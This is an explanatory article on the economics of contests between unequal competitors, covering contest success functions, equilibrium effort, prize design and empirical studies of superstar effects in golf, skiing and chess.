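# Contests between unequal competitors: handicaps, separate brackets and prize design

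## What a contest is and how unequal skill is modelled

A contest is a competition in which entrants spend effort they cannot get back for a chance at a prize. Athletes training for a race, employees seeking the same promotion, scientists applying for one grant and firms lobbying for a licence are all in contests, and economists analyse them with a small set of shared models. In most real contests, some entrants are far more skilled than others, which affects how hard each one works. The organiser, meaning whoever sets the rules and prizes, can respond by giving weaker entrants a head start, barring the strongest, splitting the prize money, or running separate brackets for different skill levels.

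Suppose a software company offers $600 to whichever of two programmers, Vera and Paul, writes the better set of tests for a new program. Each test costs Vera $1 of her time and Paul, who takes twice as long, $2. The company pays only the winner, so the loser's time goes unpaid. How many tests each should write depends on how many they expect the other to write and on how reliably the larger set wins.

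### From effort to a chance of winning

In economics, a contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare it to a production function, the formula for how much output a firm gets from its inputs, except that a contest success function yields probabilities. The survey *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2022) sets out three standard forms.

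The economist Gordon Tullock gave his name to the most common one. In a Tullock contest, entrant i, who exerts effort eᵢ, wins with probability

pᵢ = eᵢʳ / (e₁ʳ + e₂ʳ + … + eₙʳ)

and if nobody exerts any effort, all have the same chance. With r = 1 this is a lottery contest: each test is a raffle ticket, and a programmer who wrote two thirds of the tests wins two thirds of the time. The exponent r expresses how closely the outcome follows effort. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and as r rises even a small lead becomes decisive.

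| r | Vera's chance with 110 tests to Paul's 100 | Vera's chance with 200 tests to Paul's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |
| 20 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% |

Sports organisers adjust something like r when they choose a format, because a longer format leaves less to chance. Chowdhury and colleagues give the examples of cricket, where a match can last a few hours or five days, and tennis, where a match can be the best of three sets or five. Some economists instead interpret r as the returns to effort. When r is above 1, doubling one's effort more than doubles one's weight in the formula.

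The bottom row of the table is the all-pay auction, in which the contestant who exerts the most effort is certain to win and every contestant bears the cost of their own effort. The name comes from an imagined auction in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the item. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, note that it has been used to model lobbying, research races and promotions.

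The remaining form is the rank-order tournament, which Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, devised to explain pay inside firms. They had noticed that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills triple in a day, and they proposed that the salary is a prize for which everyone lower down is competing. In their model an entrant's output is effort plus luck, and the higher output wins. Entrant 1 therefore beats entrant 2 with probability

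P = G(e₁ − e₂)

where G(x) is the probability that entrant 2's luck exceeds entrant 1's by less than x. If each programmer's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tests, a lead of 100 tests wins 76% of the time.

In the rank-order tournament, only the difference between efforts matters, whereas the Tullock formula depends on their ratio. If Vera writes 200 tests and Paul writes 100, her chance of winning is 76% in the tournament and 67% in a lottery contest. If they write 1,100 and 1,000 instead, her lead is still 100, so her chance in the tournament stays at 76%, but in the lottery contest it falls to 52%. Choosing between the two forms therefore means deciding whether a fixed lead matters less as everybody works harder.

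The three forms are still related. Baye and colleagues point out that the rank-order tournament becomes an all-pay auction as luck vanishes, just as the Tullock contest does when r grows without limit. Economists rely on these three forms largely because they can solve them. In *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, Kirkegaard (2024) builds a fourth, in which effort raises the chance that an entrant's performance comes from a good distribution rather than a bad one. Some of the usual predictions reverse in this model, which is a reason to be cautious about advice that rests on a single form.

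### Cost, ability and prize value

Paul is the weaker entrant because tests cost him more. He could also be weaker because his work counts for less or because he wants the prize less. In much of contest theory, these three disadvantages are equivalent.

If p is a programmer's chance of winning and e is the number of tests, Vera's expected payoff is 600p − e and Paul's is 600p − 2e. Halving all of Paul's payoffs, to 300p − e, doesn't change which one is largest, so he makes the same choice. He therefore behaves exactly like someone as quick as Vera who values the prize at only $300. In general, an entrant with prize value v and cost c per unit of effort acts like one with prize value v/c and a cost of 1. Baye and colleagues use this step to treat entrants with a higher prize value as the stronger players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order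 Contests*, where entrants choose among several contests.

A difference in what effort achieves can also be expressed as a difference in cost. Suppose an hour costs each programmer $20, and Vera finishes 20 tests in it while Paul finishes 10. If we measure effort in hours, they have equal costs but unequal ability. If we measure it in tests, they have unequal costs, with Paul again paying $2 per test and Vera $1. Chowdhury and colleagues state that all three kinds of skill gap are equivalent for risk-neutral entrants, people who care only about their average winnings. This equivalence is mathematical, and they also review a laboratory experiment in which people did not treat the three kinds alike.

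The choice of units does matter when adding efforts together. Suppose Vera and Paul each work 6 hours, producing 120 and 60 tests. After the company changes its rules, Vera works 5 hours and Paul works 7.5. Total hours rise from 12 to 12.5, but total tests fall from 180 to 175. Whether total effort has risen therefore depends on which the company counts, and a company that wants tests should not judge the new rules by hours. Units matter for payoffs too. A gain of 50 on Paul's rescaled list is worth $100, so anyone adding it to Vera's gains must first convert it back to dollars.

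### Equilibrium, and why effort is sometimes random

To predict what entrants do, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each entrant, such that no one could do better by changing only their own choice. The simplest case is two programmers who are both as quick as Vera. In a lottery contest for $600, their equilibrium is 150 tests each. Each has an even chance of winning, worth $300, and spends $150, for an expected gain of $150. If one programmer cut back to 100 tests while the other stayed at 150, their own expected gain would fall to $140. If they went up to 200 instead, it would fall to about $143.

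If the larger set wins for certain, as in the all-pay auction, no pair of fixed numbers of tests is an equilibrium. If both competitors plan to write 200 tests, either could write 201 and turn an even chance into a sure win for one more dollar. If one plans 200 and the other 150, the second would lose $150 and would do better to write none or 201, while the first could drop to 151 and still win. The outbidding can continue until the numbers approach 600, where winning barely covers the cost of the work. Then one of them gives up, the other can win with a single test, and outbidding is worthwhile again.

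In one equilibrium, each programmer chooses how many tests to write by drawing a number between 0 and 600, with every value equally likely. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Against such a rival, a programmer who writes x tests wins the $600 prize with probability x/600, so the expected winnings are x dollars, the same as the cost of writing the tests. Every number in the range therefore brings an average gain of zero, and neither programmer has a reason to prefer one to another. Real entrants need not literally randomise, but their effort must be hard to predict, because a rival who could foresee it could win by doing slightly more. On average each programmer writes 300 tests, so together they spend the full value of the prize, twice as much as in the lottery contest. Unequal entrants also randomise, but the weaker one sometimes makes no effort at all.

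Baye and colleagues prove that an all-pay auction has infinitely many equilibria when one strong entrant faces two or more weaker ones who are equal to each other. Total effort differs between these equilibria, so an organiser cannot predict a single level of effort from the rules. It is highest when only one of the weaker entrants competes.

Entrants in a Tullock contest begin to randomise their effort well before r reaches infinity. Chowdhury and colleagues collect results showing that two equal entrants each choose a single effort level when r is at most 2, and both randomise when it is higher. If the prize is worth twice as much to one entrant as to the other, equilibria without randomising exist only up to about r = 1.38.

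Luck plays the corresponding part in the rank-order tournament. Lazear and Rosen assume that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. For two equal entrants, equilibrium effort then satisfies

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The left side is the cost of one more unit of effort. The right side is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's, multiplied by g(0), which is roughly the chance that one more unit tips the result. In this example, the 100th test costs $1, the 200th $2 and so on in proportion, and the winner gets $600 and the loser nothing. With the bell curve from before, each programmer writes about 169 tests at a cost of $143, for an expected prize of $300. With half the spread of luck, the same equation gives about 339 tests each, at a cost of $573. Because that exceeds the expected prize, either programmer would do better to write almost no tests. These efforts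 are therefore not an equilibrium, and no other pair of fixed efforts is either. Lazear and Rosen conclude that their tournaments work only when chance is a significant factor.

The models above assume that entrants know how skilled their rivals are. In other models, each entrant knows only their own skill and the general spread of skill in the field, so nobody needs to randomise their effort. Deng and colleagues show that, once an entrant has chosen which contest to join, their equilibrium effort depends only on their own skill. Rivals still cannot predict that effort because they do not know the entrant's skill.

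### What organisers want

Suppose that under one set of rules Vera writes 300 tests and Paul none, and that under another she writes 170 and he writes 150. The second set of rules produces more tests overall, but the first produces the most tests from a single programmer and guarantees that Vera, the abler one, wins the prize. Which rules are better depends on the company's purpose.

Most contest models assume that the organiser wants to maximise total effort, summed over all entrants. This suits settings where everyone's work has value, such as students preparing for an exam. It is perverse in settings such as lobbying, where the money firms spend may be pure waste and a sensible organiser would want less of it. A company that will use only the winning set of tests, or a research sponsor who needs one good invention, cares about best effort, the highest single result.

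A recruiter wants to pick the most able candidate, so effort matters mostly because it helps show who that is. Lazear and Rosen suggest that a knockout tournament can identify that candidate cheaply. First-round winners are on average more able than losers, so matching winners with each other narrows the field towards the best.

Lazear and Rosen observe that spectators at a horse race care about both the winner's speed and the closeness of the race. These aims can conflict. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a model by Runkel in which raising the favourite's costs makes the contest closer but lowers total performance. A more familiar way to make a contest closer is a handicap, a rule that makes the same performance count differently for different entrants. According to World Wide Words' *Handicap*, the word comes from "hand in cap", a bartering game in which an umpire named the sum that would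 make a swap of two goods fair and the players put their hands into a cap to accept or refuse. Horse racing adopted the idea in the seventeenth century, with an umpire proposing the extra weight the better horse should carry.

Other organisers want wide participation. They may count every entrant or, as in one version of Deng and colleagues' model, only those above some level of skill. Still others want the widest range of results. If the company wants its testers to find as many different faults as possible, a hundred tests that all expose the same fault are worth little more than one. The three standard models cannot represent this aim because they reduce each entrant's work to a single number.

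The best design can depend heavily on the organiser's aim. In a model of very large contests, *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) finds that an organiser who wants to maximise total effort should award the prize partly by lottery, even when everyone's effort is visible. This does not hold for an organiser who cares only about the winners' effort. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an organiser who can see how skilled the applicants are, admits only the best of them, and divides a fixed budget into prizes. To maximise the highest individual effort, the organiser should admit two people and give the whole budget to the winner. To maximise total effort, if each unit of effort is as hard for an entrant as the last, the organiser should usually admit many more, up to about 32% of a large pool of applicants, and give equal prizes to all of them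 except whoever comes last. With 1,000 applicants, that could mean about 316 entrants and 315 prizes.

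## How a skill gap changes each contestant's effort

Economists call the fall in effort attributed to a skill gap between entrants the discouragement effect. In the standard account, which Chowdhury and colleagues summarise, the weaker entrant cuts back because they have little chance of winning, and the stronger entrant then eases off because they face less of a challenge. Another common claim is that a gap makes weak entrants give up and strong ones work harder. Which happens depends on how many entrants there are, what they know about each other, and which contest between equals is used as the comparison.

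### Two entrants

Suppose a strong entrant values the prize at 100 and a weak one values it at 50. The same numbers describe two people who both value it at 100, one of whom pays twice as much for each unit of effort. In a lottery contest, if the strong entrant makes effort e₁ and the weak one e₂, the strong entrant's expected payoff is

100 × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − e₁

One more unit of effort costs 1 and adds 100 × e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² to the expected winnings. At the best choice these are equal. For the weak entrant, the matching condition is that 50 × e₁/(e₁ + e₂)² equals 1. Both conditions hold only if e₁ is twice e₂, which gives efforts of 22.2 and 11.1. For any two prize values v₁ and v₂, the equilibrium is

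e₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)²  and  e₂ = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)²

When two entrants are equal, each exerts effort worth a quarter of the prize's value to them. Against an equal, the strong entrant, who values the prize at 100, would therefore exert 25, and the weak one, who values it at 50, would exert 12.5. When they face each other, the gap lowers both efforts by 11%.

The two entrants cut back for opposite reasons. The strong entrant's best reply to a rival's effort of y is √(100y) − y, which rises until y reaches 25 and then falls. Its rival gives only 11.1 and is not much of a threat, so 22.2 is enough. The weak entrant's best reply is √(50y) − y, which peaks when the rival gives 12.5. Its rival gives 22.2, well past that point, so trying to keep up is no longer worthwhile.

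The gap has a larger effect in the all-pay auction. The weak entrant will never pick an effort above 50, so the strong one never needs to either. In the equilibrium that Baye and colleagues set out, the strong entrant picks an effort between 0 and 50, with every value equally likely. The weak entrant makes no effort half the time and otherwise picks from the same range. A strong entrant who picks x therefore wins with probability (50 + x)/100. That chance is worth 50 + x, which leaves 50 after subtracting the effort, whatever x is. A weak entrant who picks x wins with probability x/50. That chance is worth x, which leaves zero after subtracting the effort, so neither entrant can gain by choosing differently.

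| Contest | Strong entrant against the weak one | Strong entrant against an equal | Weak entrant against the strong one | Weak entrant against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 22.2 | 25 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| All-pay auction (average) | 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |

### Equal prize values and unequal ability

Vera and Paul, the programmers who can write a test for $1 and $2 respectively, are competing for $600. They act as if a test cost each of them $1 but the prize were worth $600 to Vera and $300 to Paul. In a lottery contest, Vera therefore writes about 133 tests and Paul about 67. Vera writes twice as many tests, but they spend the same amount of money or time, about $133 each.

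Many models therefore give both entrants the same prize value and the same cost of effort, and make one person's effort count for more. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, include the lottery version. If the prize is worth 100 to both entrants and one is a times as able as the other, each makes an effort of

100 × a/(1 + a)²

When two entrants are equally able, each exerts an effort of 25. This falls to 22.2 each if one entrant is twice as able as the other, 16 if four times as able and 8.3 if ten times as able. Both entrants exert equal effort however large the gap in ability.

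Giebe and Gürtler (2024) note in *Player strength and effort in contests* that the rank-order tournament has the same property when ability adds to output. Extra effort changes the result only when the scores are nearly level, and the gap is the same size for both contestants, so an extra test is as likely to change the result for Vera as for Paul. In the previous section's tournament, two equal programmers wrote about 169 tests each. If Vera's greater skill adds 100 tests to her score however many she writes, near ties become rarer, and she and Paul each write about 132.

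### Adding rivals

With three or more entrants, the strong and the weak can move in opposite directions. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the lottery contest for any number of unequal entrants. If all n of them take part, total effort E and each entrant's effort eᵢ are

E = (n − 1)/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ)  and  eᵢ = E × (1 − E/vᵢ)

Here is what happens to an entrant with a prize value of 100 as more rivals with a value of 50 join:

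| Weak rivals | Strong entrant's effort | Each weak entrant's effort | Total effort | Strong entrant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 60% |
| 3 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 57% |
| 10 | 24.9 | 2.3 | 47.6 | 52% |

Adding a second weak rival raises the opposing effort that the strong entrant faces from 11.1 units to 16. This is closer to 25, the level of opposition at which the strong entrant's effort peaks, so the strong entrant works harder. Each weak entrant now faces 32 units instead of 22.2 and works less, because this is further above the 12.5 units of opposition at which its own effort peaks. The strong entrant's effort never exceeds 25 units, however many weak rivals join.

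Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proves that an additional entrant always raises total effort in this contest and lowers everyone else's chance of winning, though each contestant's own effort may rise or fall. A strong newcomer affects weak contestants more than a weak newcomer does. If the third entrant also values the prize at 100, the two strong entrants each put in 25 units of effort and the weak one puts in none.

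When there is a third entrant, people who want the prize equally but differ in ability also no longer spend the same amount. Three equal entrants competing for a prize worth 100 would each spend 22.2. If one of them becomes twice as able as the others, that person spends 24 and the others spend 16 each. The number of rivals hasn't changed, so in this example the skill gap alone raises the stronger entrant's effort and lowers that of the weaker ones.

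Giebe and Gürtler find that, under fairly general conditions on ability and luck, stronger entrants work harder in any rank-order tournament with at least three entrants and a single prize. Weaker entrants work harder if everyone except the last-placed entrant gets the same prize. Effort is worthwhile when it might lift an entrant past the score needed for a prize. Strong entrants are near that score more often when only first place wins a prize, and weak entrants are near it more often when only last place gets nothing.

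Adding a rival does not always make the strong entrant try harder, however. Suppose a second weak entrant, who also values the prize at 50, joins an all-pay auction in which everyone knows everyone's prize value. In one possible equilibrium, the newcomer stays inactive and the strong entrant's average effort stays at 25. If the two weak entrants behave alike, the formulas of Baye and colleagues give the strong entrant an average effort of about 22.4, and total effort falls from 37.5 to 36.2. The strong entrant still has no reason to put in more than 50, and the two weak entrants hold back partly because of each other.

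### When entrants know only their own ability

In a large open competition, people rarely know exactly whom they are up against. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, analyse an all-pay auction in which each entrant knows their own ability and only the general spread of ability among the others. Ability takes the form of a cost c per unit of effort, drawn separately for each entrant from a range that runs from some positive minimum up to 1. Let F(a) be the share of people whose cost is at most a, and F′ its density. With n entrants and one prize worth 1, an entrant with cost c makes an effort of

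A(c) = (n − 1) × ∫ (1/a) × (1 − F(a))ⁿ⁻² × F′(a) da, taken from a = c to a = 1

An entrant with the highest possible cost of effort makes no effort, and effort rises steadily with ability. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three entrants have costs per unit of effort spread evenly between ½ and 1. An entrant with a cost of ¾ makes an effort of 0.30. The most able entrant, with a cost of ½, makes an effort of 1.55, at a total cost of 77% of the prize's value.

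Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, restates the model in prize values, which makes the effect of adding an entrant easier to see. If every entrant's value v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and effort costs 1 per unit, equilibrium effort is

((n − 1)/n) × vⁿ

| Entrant's value v | Effort with 2 entrants | Effort with 3 entrants | Effort with 10 entrants |
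|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.010 | under 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.051 |
| 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.314 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

Going from two entrants to three lowers effort for everyone below 0.75 and raises it for everyone above.

Adding a second rival lowers the effort of entrants whose value is below 0.75 and raises the effort of those above it. With one rival, an entrant who works as hard as people of value w do wins with probability w, so each step up the scale adds the same amount to the chance of winning. With two rivals, the probability is w². A step up then adds less than before when w is below 0.5, because beating one opponent usually still means losing to the other, and more when w is above 0.5. An entrant's effort reflects all the steps up to their own level, so the gains above 0.5 don't fully offset the losses below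 it until w reaches 0.75.

The larger the field, the fewer contestants work harder when another joins. Going from n entrants to n + 1 raises effort only for those with ability above 1 − 1/n², which is 0.89 when a fourth entrant joins and 0.99 when an eleventh does. Most contestants in a large field therefore do less when it grows further, while a few at the top do more. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) reports the same pattern among competitive programmers.

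### The choice of comparison

The table of two-person contests compared each entrant in the 100-and-50 pair with someone competing against an equal. An organiser might instead compare the pair with two entrants of middling strength. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that results depend so much on choices like this that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in single-round contests.

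Some models do offer an obvious comparison. If the prize is worth 100 to everyone in a two-person lottery contest and only ability differs, two experts give 25 each and so do two novices. Any effort below 25 must then come from the gap. Yet other models of this type predict the opposite effect. Drugov and Ryvkin construct one in which the strong entrant's chance of winning is

½ + a × e₁ − e₂/a

where a is the ratio of the two abilities and each unit of effort costs more than the last. An advantage of a = 2 doubles the strong entrant's effort and halves the weak one's. Two equal entrants who each gave 1 unit would thus become a pair giving 2 and ½, so total effort rises by a quarter, as long as costs are high enough that the weak entrant does not prefer to quit. In a lottery contest, extra effort loses its value when the result is already nearly certain. In this model a unit of the strong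 entrant's effort always adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so a comfortable lead is no reason to ease off.

Drugov and Ryvkin show that when a small skill gap opens between equal contestants in models like these, one contestant's effort generally rises and the other's falls. The only widely used models they know of in which both efforts fall are the lottery contest and the closely related rank-order tournament. The standard account, that both contestants try less, is therefore often wrong even where total effort falls.

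When entrants differ in prize value or cost, equals work harder the more the prize is worth to them, so there is no single contest between equals to compare with. The unequal pair in the lottery contest gives 22.2 and 11.1, or 33.3 in total. Four possible comparisons are:

| Prize value of two equal entrants | Effort of each | Total effort | Effect of having 100 and 50 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
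| 100 | 25.0 | 50.0 | total falls |
| 75 | 18.8 | 37.5 | total falls |
| 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | no change in total |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25.0 | total rises |

The strong entrant's effort of 22.2 is lower than 25 but higher than 18.8. The weak entrant's 11.1 is lower than the effort in every row.

Total effort stays the same in the third row because in this contest it is always half the harmonic mean of the two prize values, an average that gives more weight to the smaller number. Keeping the harmonic mean of values fixed is the same as keeping the ordinary average of costs fixed. Vera and Paul, with costs of $1 and $2 per test, write 200 tests between them, as would two programmers who each paid $1.50. If an analyst instead averaged their equivalent prize values of $600 and $300, the comparison would be with two people who each valued the prize at $450 and paid $1 per test. That pair would write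 225 tests, so the gap would appear to reduce the total by 25. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that whenever one of the usual averages determines total effort in this way, some ways of widening the gap lower total effort and others raise it.

The right comparison depends on what the organiser can change. The first row applies to an organiser who can replace the weak entrant with a second strong one, and the last row applies to one who can only find a second weak entrant. A sports league that moves money from rich teams to poor ones is closer to the second row.

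*Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests* (Ryvkin, 2013) studies changes like the league's, which widen or narrow the spread of abilities without changing the average. Stein had found that more varied prize values lower total effort in a lottery contest, provided nobody drops out and each unit of effort costs the same. Ryvkin allows each further unit to cost more than the last. More varied ability then raises total effort if costs are not too steep and lowers it if they are steep enough, whether or not entrants know each other's ability. The method is an approximation for fairly small differences in ability, so it is of little use for a novice facing a champion.

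Drugov and Ryvkin leave out the all-pay auction because it has no equilibrium in which entrants choose definite efforts. The case that a skill gap discourages effort is much stronger there. Total effort averages 37.5 for the unequal pair, worth 100 and 50, compared with 100 for two entrants worth 100, 75 for two worth 75, and 50 for two worth 50. Even replacing the strong entrant with a second weak one would therefore raise total effort. The prediction of discouragement thus depends least on which equal pair is used for comparison when effort alone decides the result.

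Drugov and Ryvkin object to treating lower effort as an automatic consequence of inequality. They accept that a model with discouragement may describe a particular contest well, and that psychological factors outside the standard models may also discourage people. They do not conclude that organisers should stop trying to even up contests.

### Early leads

Even equally matched entrants have different incentives once one is ahead. Suppose two people who both value a prize at 100 play a best-of-three series in which each round is a lottery contest. If each has won a round, the last round is an ordinary contest between equals, in which each spends 25 and has an expected net gain of 25. In the second round, the leader gets 100 by winning and an expected 25 by losing, so winning the round is worth 75. The trailing entrant gets an expected 25 by winning and nothing by losing, so winning it is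 worth only 25. The leader therefore spends 14.1 and the trailing entrant 4.7, and the leader wins the round three times in four. Including the chance of a third round, whoever wins the first round wins the series seven times in eight.

An early lead therefore discourages both entrants in the second round. But it also makes winning the first round more valuable, and each entrant spends 16.4 there. Together they spend an average of 64 over the series, more than the 50 they would spend in a single round.

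The result is different if they were unequal to begin with:

| Prize values | Total effort, one round | Total effort, best of three | Strong entrant's chance, one round | Strong entrant's chance, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 64 | – | – |
| 100 and 50 | 33 | 27 | 67% | 86% |

The strong entrant wins the first round 83% of the time. The second round is then worth 55.6 to the strong entrant and only 5.6 to the weak one, who makes almost no effort. If the weak entrant wins the first round, the second is worth 44.4 to each and they compete as equals. This happens only 17% of the time, so the longer format mostly adds rounds with little competition. An organiser who extends a contest to make the result more reliable may get less effort from an unequal pair.

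In the all-pay version, which Chowdhury and colleagues and Drugov and Ryvkin attribute to Konrad and Kovenock, an early lead can end the competition. Two equal entrants who reach a deciding round spend, on average, the full value of the prize between them. The loser of the first round of a best-of-three therefore gains nothing by drawing level, and gives up. All the effort goes into the first round, where the two spend an average of 100 between them, the same total as in a single all-pay auction.

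*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that in a class of contests where a front-runner can build up an advantage, total effort stays below the value of the prize even as the number of rounds grows without limit. This is because the trailing entrant becomes discouraged, and the leader can then relax.

Models of patent races give similar results. Chowdhury and colleagues describe work by Harris and Vickers in which the leading firm invests more than the follower, both invest more as the gap narrows, and the follower drops out if the lead is large enough. But trailing entrants do not give up in every model. Drugov and Ryvkin cite one by Gelder in which losing the whole contest carries its own penalty and entrants care less about the future than the present. An entrant close to defeat may then make a last stand, because working hard now at least delays the loss.

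## Measured effort when rivals are unequal

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely observe effort, so they have to infer it from results such as golf scores, race times and chess mistakes. In many studies of unequal rivals, they therefore look for one competitor so dominant that everyone else's chances fall when that person enters, and compare how the others perform with and without the star.

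### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

The best-known of these studies is Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011). It covers the PGA Tour, the main men's professional golf circuit in the United States, from 1999 to 2006, when Tiger Woods dominated it. In Stein's lottery contest, when a rival becomes stronger, anyone whose chance of winning is below one half puts in less effort, and that includes practically everyone in a typical field of 144 golfers.

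Brown found that other golfers took 0.8 more strokes over a four-round tournament when Tiger Woods played, and that top-ranked players reacted most, according to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) reprints the published estimates by rank. Golfers in the top 20 took 0.6 more strokes in the first round and 1.4 more over the whole event, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 for those ranked 21st to 200th. An early abstract of Brown's paper, in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, reports no change among lower-skilled players, so the evidence was always strongest for the players ranked closest to Woods.

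Brown argued that these golfers were trying less rather than taking more risks. Golfers who gamble on difficult shots should have more very good holes and more very bad ones. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a news release from the journal's publisher, reports that golfers had fewer of both when Woods was playing. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* adds that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, as it should if golfers were responding to their chances of winning.

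The main difficulty is that Woods chose which tournaments to enter. In Babington and colleagues' data, top-20 golfers who made the halfway cut scored 6.0 strokes worse, relative to par, in events that Woods entered. Once the researchers compared each golfer with his own record on the same course and adjusted for weather, prize money and the strength of the field, the gap shrank to about 1.1 strokes. Most of the raw difference therefore came from the kind of tournament Woods preferred. The economist Brian Goff doubted that Brown had adjusted enough. In *Tiger in the House*, he pointed out that published ratings of course difficulty would have improved the estimates.

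Connolly and Rendleman, who had reported a similar Woods effect in 2009, re-examined Brown's result in 2014. According to Babington and colleagues, the pair objected that Brown had left out some tournaments that met the study's own criteria, and that the statistical tests treated different golfers' scores in the same tournament as independent. Golfers in one tournament share the same wind, grass and hole positions, so a hundred high scores on a hard day provide far less evidence than a hundred independent scores would. With the extra tournaments and a test that allowed for shared conditions, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

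Babington and colleagues then ran their own replication, with these results for top-20 golfers:

| Extra strokes when Woods played | First round | Whole event |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's estimate | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Replication on a sample like Brown's | 0.87 ± 0.71 | 1.17 ± 2.34 |
| Replication with more tournaments | 0.68 ± 0.69 | 1.09 ± 2.22 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals that allow for shared conditions within a tournament. The estimates are fairly close to Brown's, but their uncertainty is large. Over a whole event, the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice the size Brown reported. The evidence for a first-round effect is stronger, although in the larger sample that effect too falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

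Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's nearly random grouping of players and found no sign that golfers did worse when they played alongside Woods. Babington and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt the superstar effect. But Woods is just as hard to beat for golfers in other groups, so the result is mainly evidence against intimidation. Brown's explanation, that golfers try less when they are less likely to win, could still be right.

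### Other dominant competitors

To test whether the effect extended beyond Woods, Babington and colleagues looked for stars who dominated a sport but did not always compete. They ruled out darts because Phil Taylor had dominated it for too long to allow a useful comparison. They chose Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing.

When Sörenstam played, top-20 golfers scored 0.6 strokes better over the whole event, but with a margin of 1.8 strokes either way. The best skiers showed no reliable change when Maier or Vonn raced. In the men's downhill, weaker skiers were more likely to finish when Maier raced, by 5 percentage points for those ranked 11th to 50th and 8 points for those ranked lower. Babington and colleagues read this as weak evidence that a superstar brings out more effort in weaker competitors. However, the same skiers were also about two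 seconds slower, though this estimate is very imprecise. Skiing more slowly and crashing less often could equally mean they were being careful.

Chess offers a more precise measure of performance. In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) studied five champions: Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and Hou Yifan. Their data cover about 25,000 games from more than 300 elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019. A chess program compared every move with the best one available and recorded how much worse it was, in hundredths of a pawn. Players make more mistakes in complicated positions, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict how large players' mistakes would be in each position. This let them compare games of similar difficulty.

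Players facing one of the five champions lost about 2.9 hundredths of a pawn more per move than they otherwise would, compared with a normal average of 17 to 25. Their chance of losing the game rose by 18 percentage points. But anybody loses more often to a stronger opponent, and a champion may create difficulties that the difficulty measure misses. A better test of discouragement is how the other players performed against each other when a champion was in the tournament. Across the five champions combined, their presence made no measurable difference to these games.

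The results differed between individual champions. When either Karpov or Kasparov took part without the other, the top quarter of the remaining players gave away about 0.017 pawns less per move. When Hou Yifan took part, the top quarter gave away 0.05 pawns more per move, and their chance of losing a game rose by 18 percentage points. Bilen and Matros conclude that a slightly stronger star motivates other players, while an overwhelmingly stronger one makes them play worse.

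That conclusion relies heavily on the data for Hou Yifan, which cover only four tournaments with her and six without. The other champions do not fit it neatly. Karpov won 26 of 32 tournaments between 1976 and 1983, while Carlsen won 21 of 35 between 2013 and 2019. If greater dominance did more harm, Karpov's rivals should have fared worse than Carlsen's, yet they improved slightly more.

In some sports, a faster rival makes athletes perform better for reasons that contest models leave out. Bilen and Matros cite a study by Yamane and Hayashi in which swimmers went faster when the swimmer in the next lane was faster. This happened in freestyle, where swimmers can see their neighbours, but not in backstroke, where they mostly can't.

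### Why scores are an imperfect measure of effort

Brown's count of very good and very bad holes addressed the possibility that scores got worse because golfers took more risks, not because they tried less hard. A weaker competitor may need an unusual result to win. A golfer whose steady play would finish five strokes behind the leader might attempt shots that usually add a stroke but occasionally save two. The golfer's average score would then get worse with no drop in effort. In skiing, failed gambles can also be missing from the data, because a skier who crashes has no finishing time.

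Pressure can have a similar effect. A nervous chess player may concentrate harder than usual and still make more mistakes. Bilen and Matros model this kind of choking as a higher cost of effort, but they cannot tell from their data whether a player tried less or tried and failed. Television can add to the pressure on golfers, and Babington and colleagues had no viewing figures to adjust for it.

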